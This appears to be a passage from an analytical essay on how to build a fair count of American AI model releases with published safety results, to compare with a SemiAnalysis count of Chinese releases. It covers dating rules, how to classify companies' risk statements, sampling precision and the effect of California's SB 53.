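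### What a matched American count would need

A fair comparison would start with the leading American developers of 2026, not just the three companies best known for system cards. Adding Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia could change the result a lot. Anthropic releases little besides its main Claude models, so its disclosure rate would probably be high, but it would add few entries to the total.

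A comparable list would need a separate entry for every size, snapshot and specialised model, and would have to treat base models and compressed copies as the Chinese list does. It would cover 2021 to 15 September 2026. It would also need to show results by year, because OpenAI, Google and Meta were already releasing models before system cards became common.

Dating by first appearance would count against some American developers. OpenAI tested GPT-4o under another name on Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, shortly before launching it. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April. Under the SemiAnalysis rule, that card was 22 days late, even though Google still described the model as experimental.

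The rule for what qualifies as a published result would have to be applied just as strictly. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it announced that the model posed no more than a "medium" risk in any category it tracked. Someone would have to decide whether this was a substantive finding or only a claim that the company had tested the model. If SemiAnalysis put similar statements by Chinese developers among its ten unsupported claims, OpenAI's would belong there too. It would be safest for the same two people to classify both lists, with a Chinese speaker searching the Chinese material.

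The researchers could compile a full list of American releases and search for safety results for only a random sample of them. If 15% of American releases had published safety results, a sample of 200 would usually give a figure between 10% and 20%, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 3.6%.

Even a well-matched count would reflect differences in law as well as in company behavior. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Chinese rules require companies to give their assessments to the regulator. A higher American share in 2026 could therefore reflect the duty to publish, so figures from earlier years would be better evidence of what companies do by choice.
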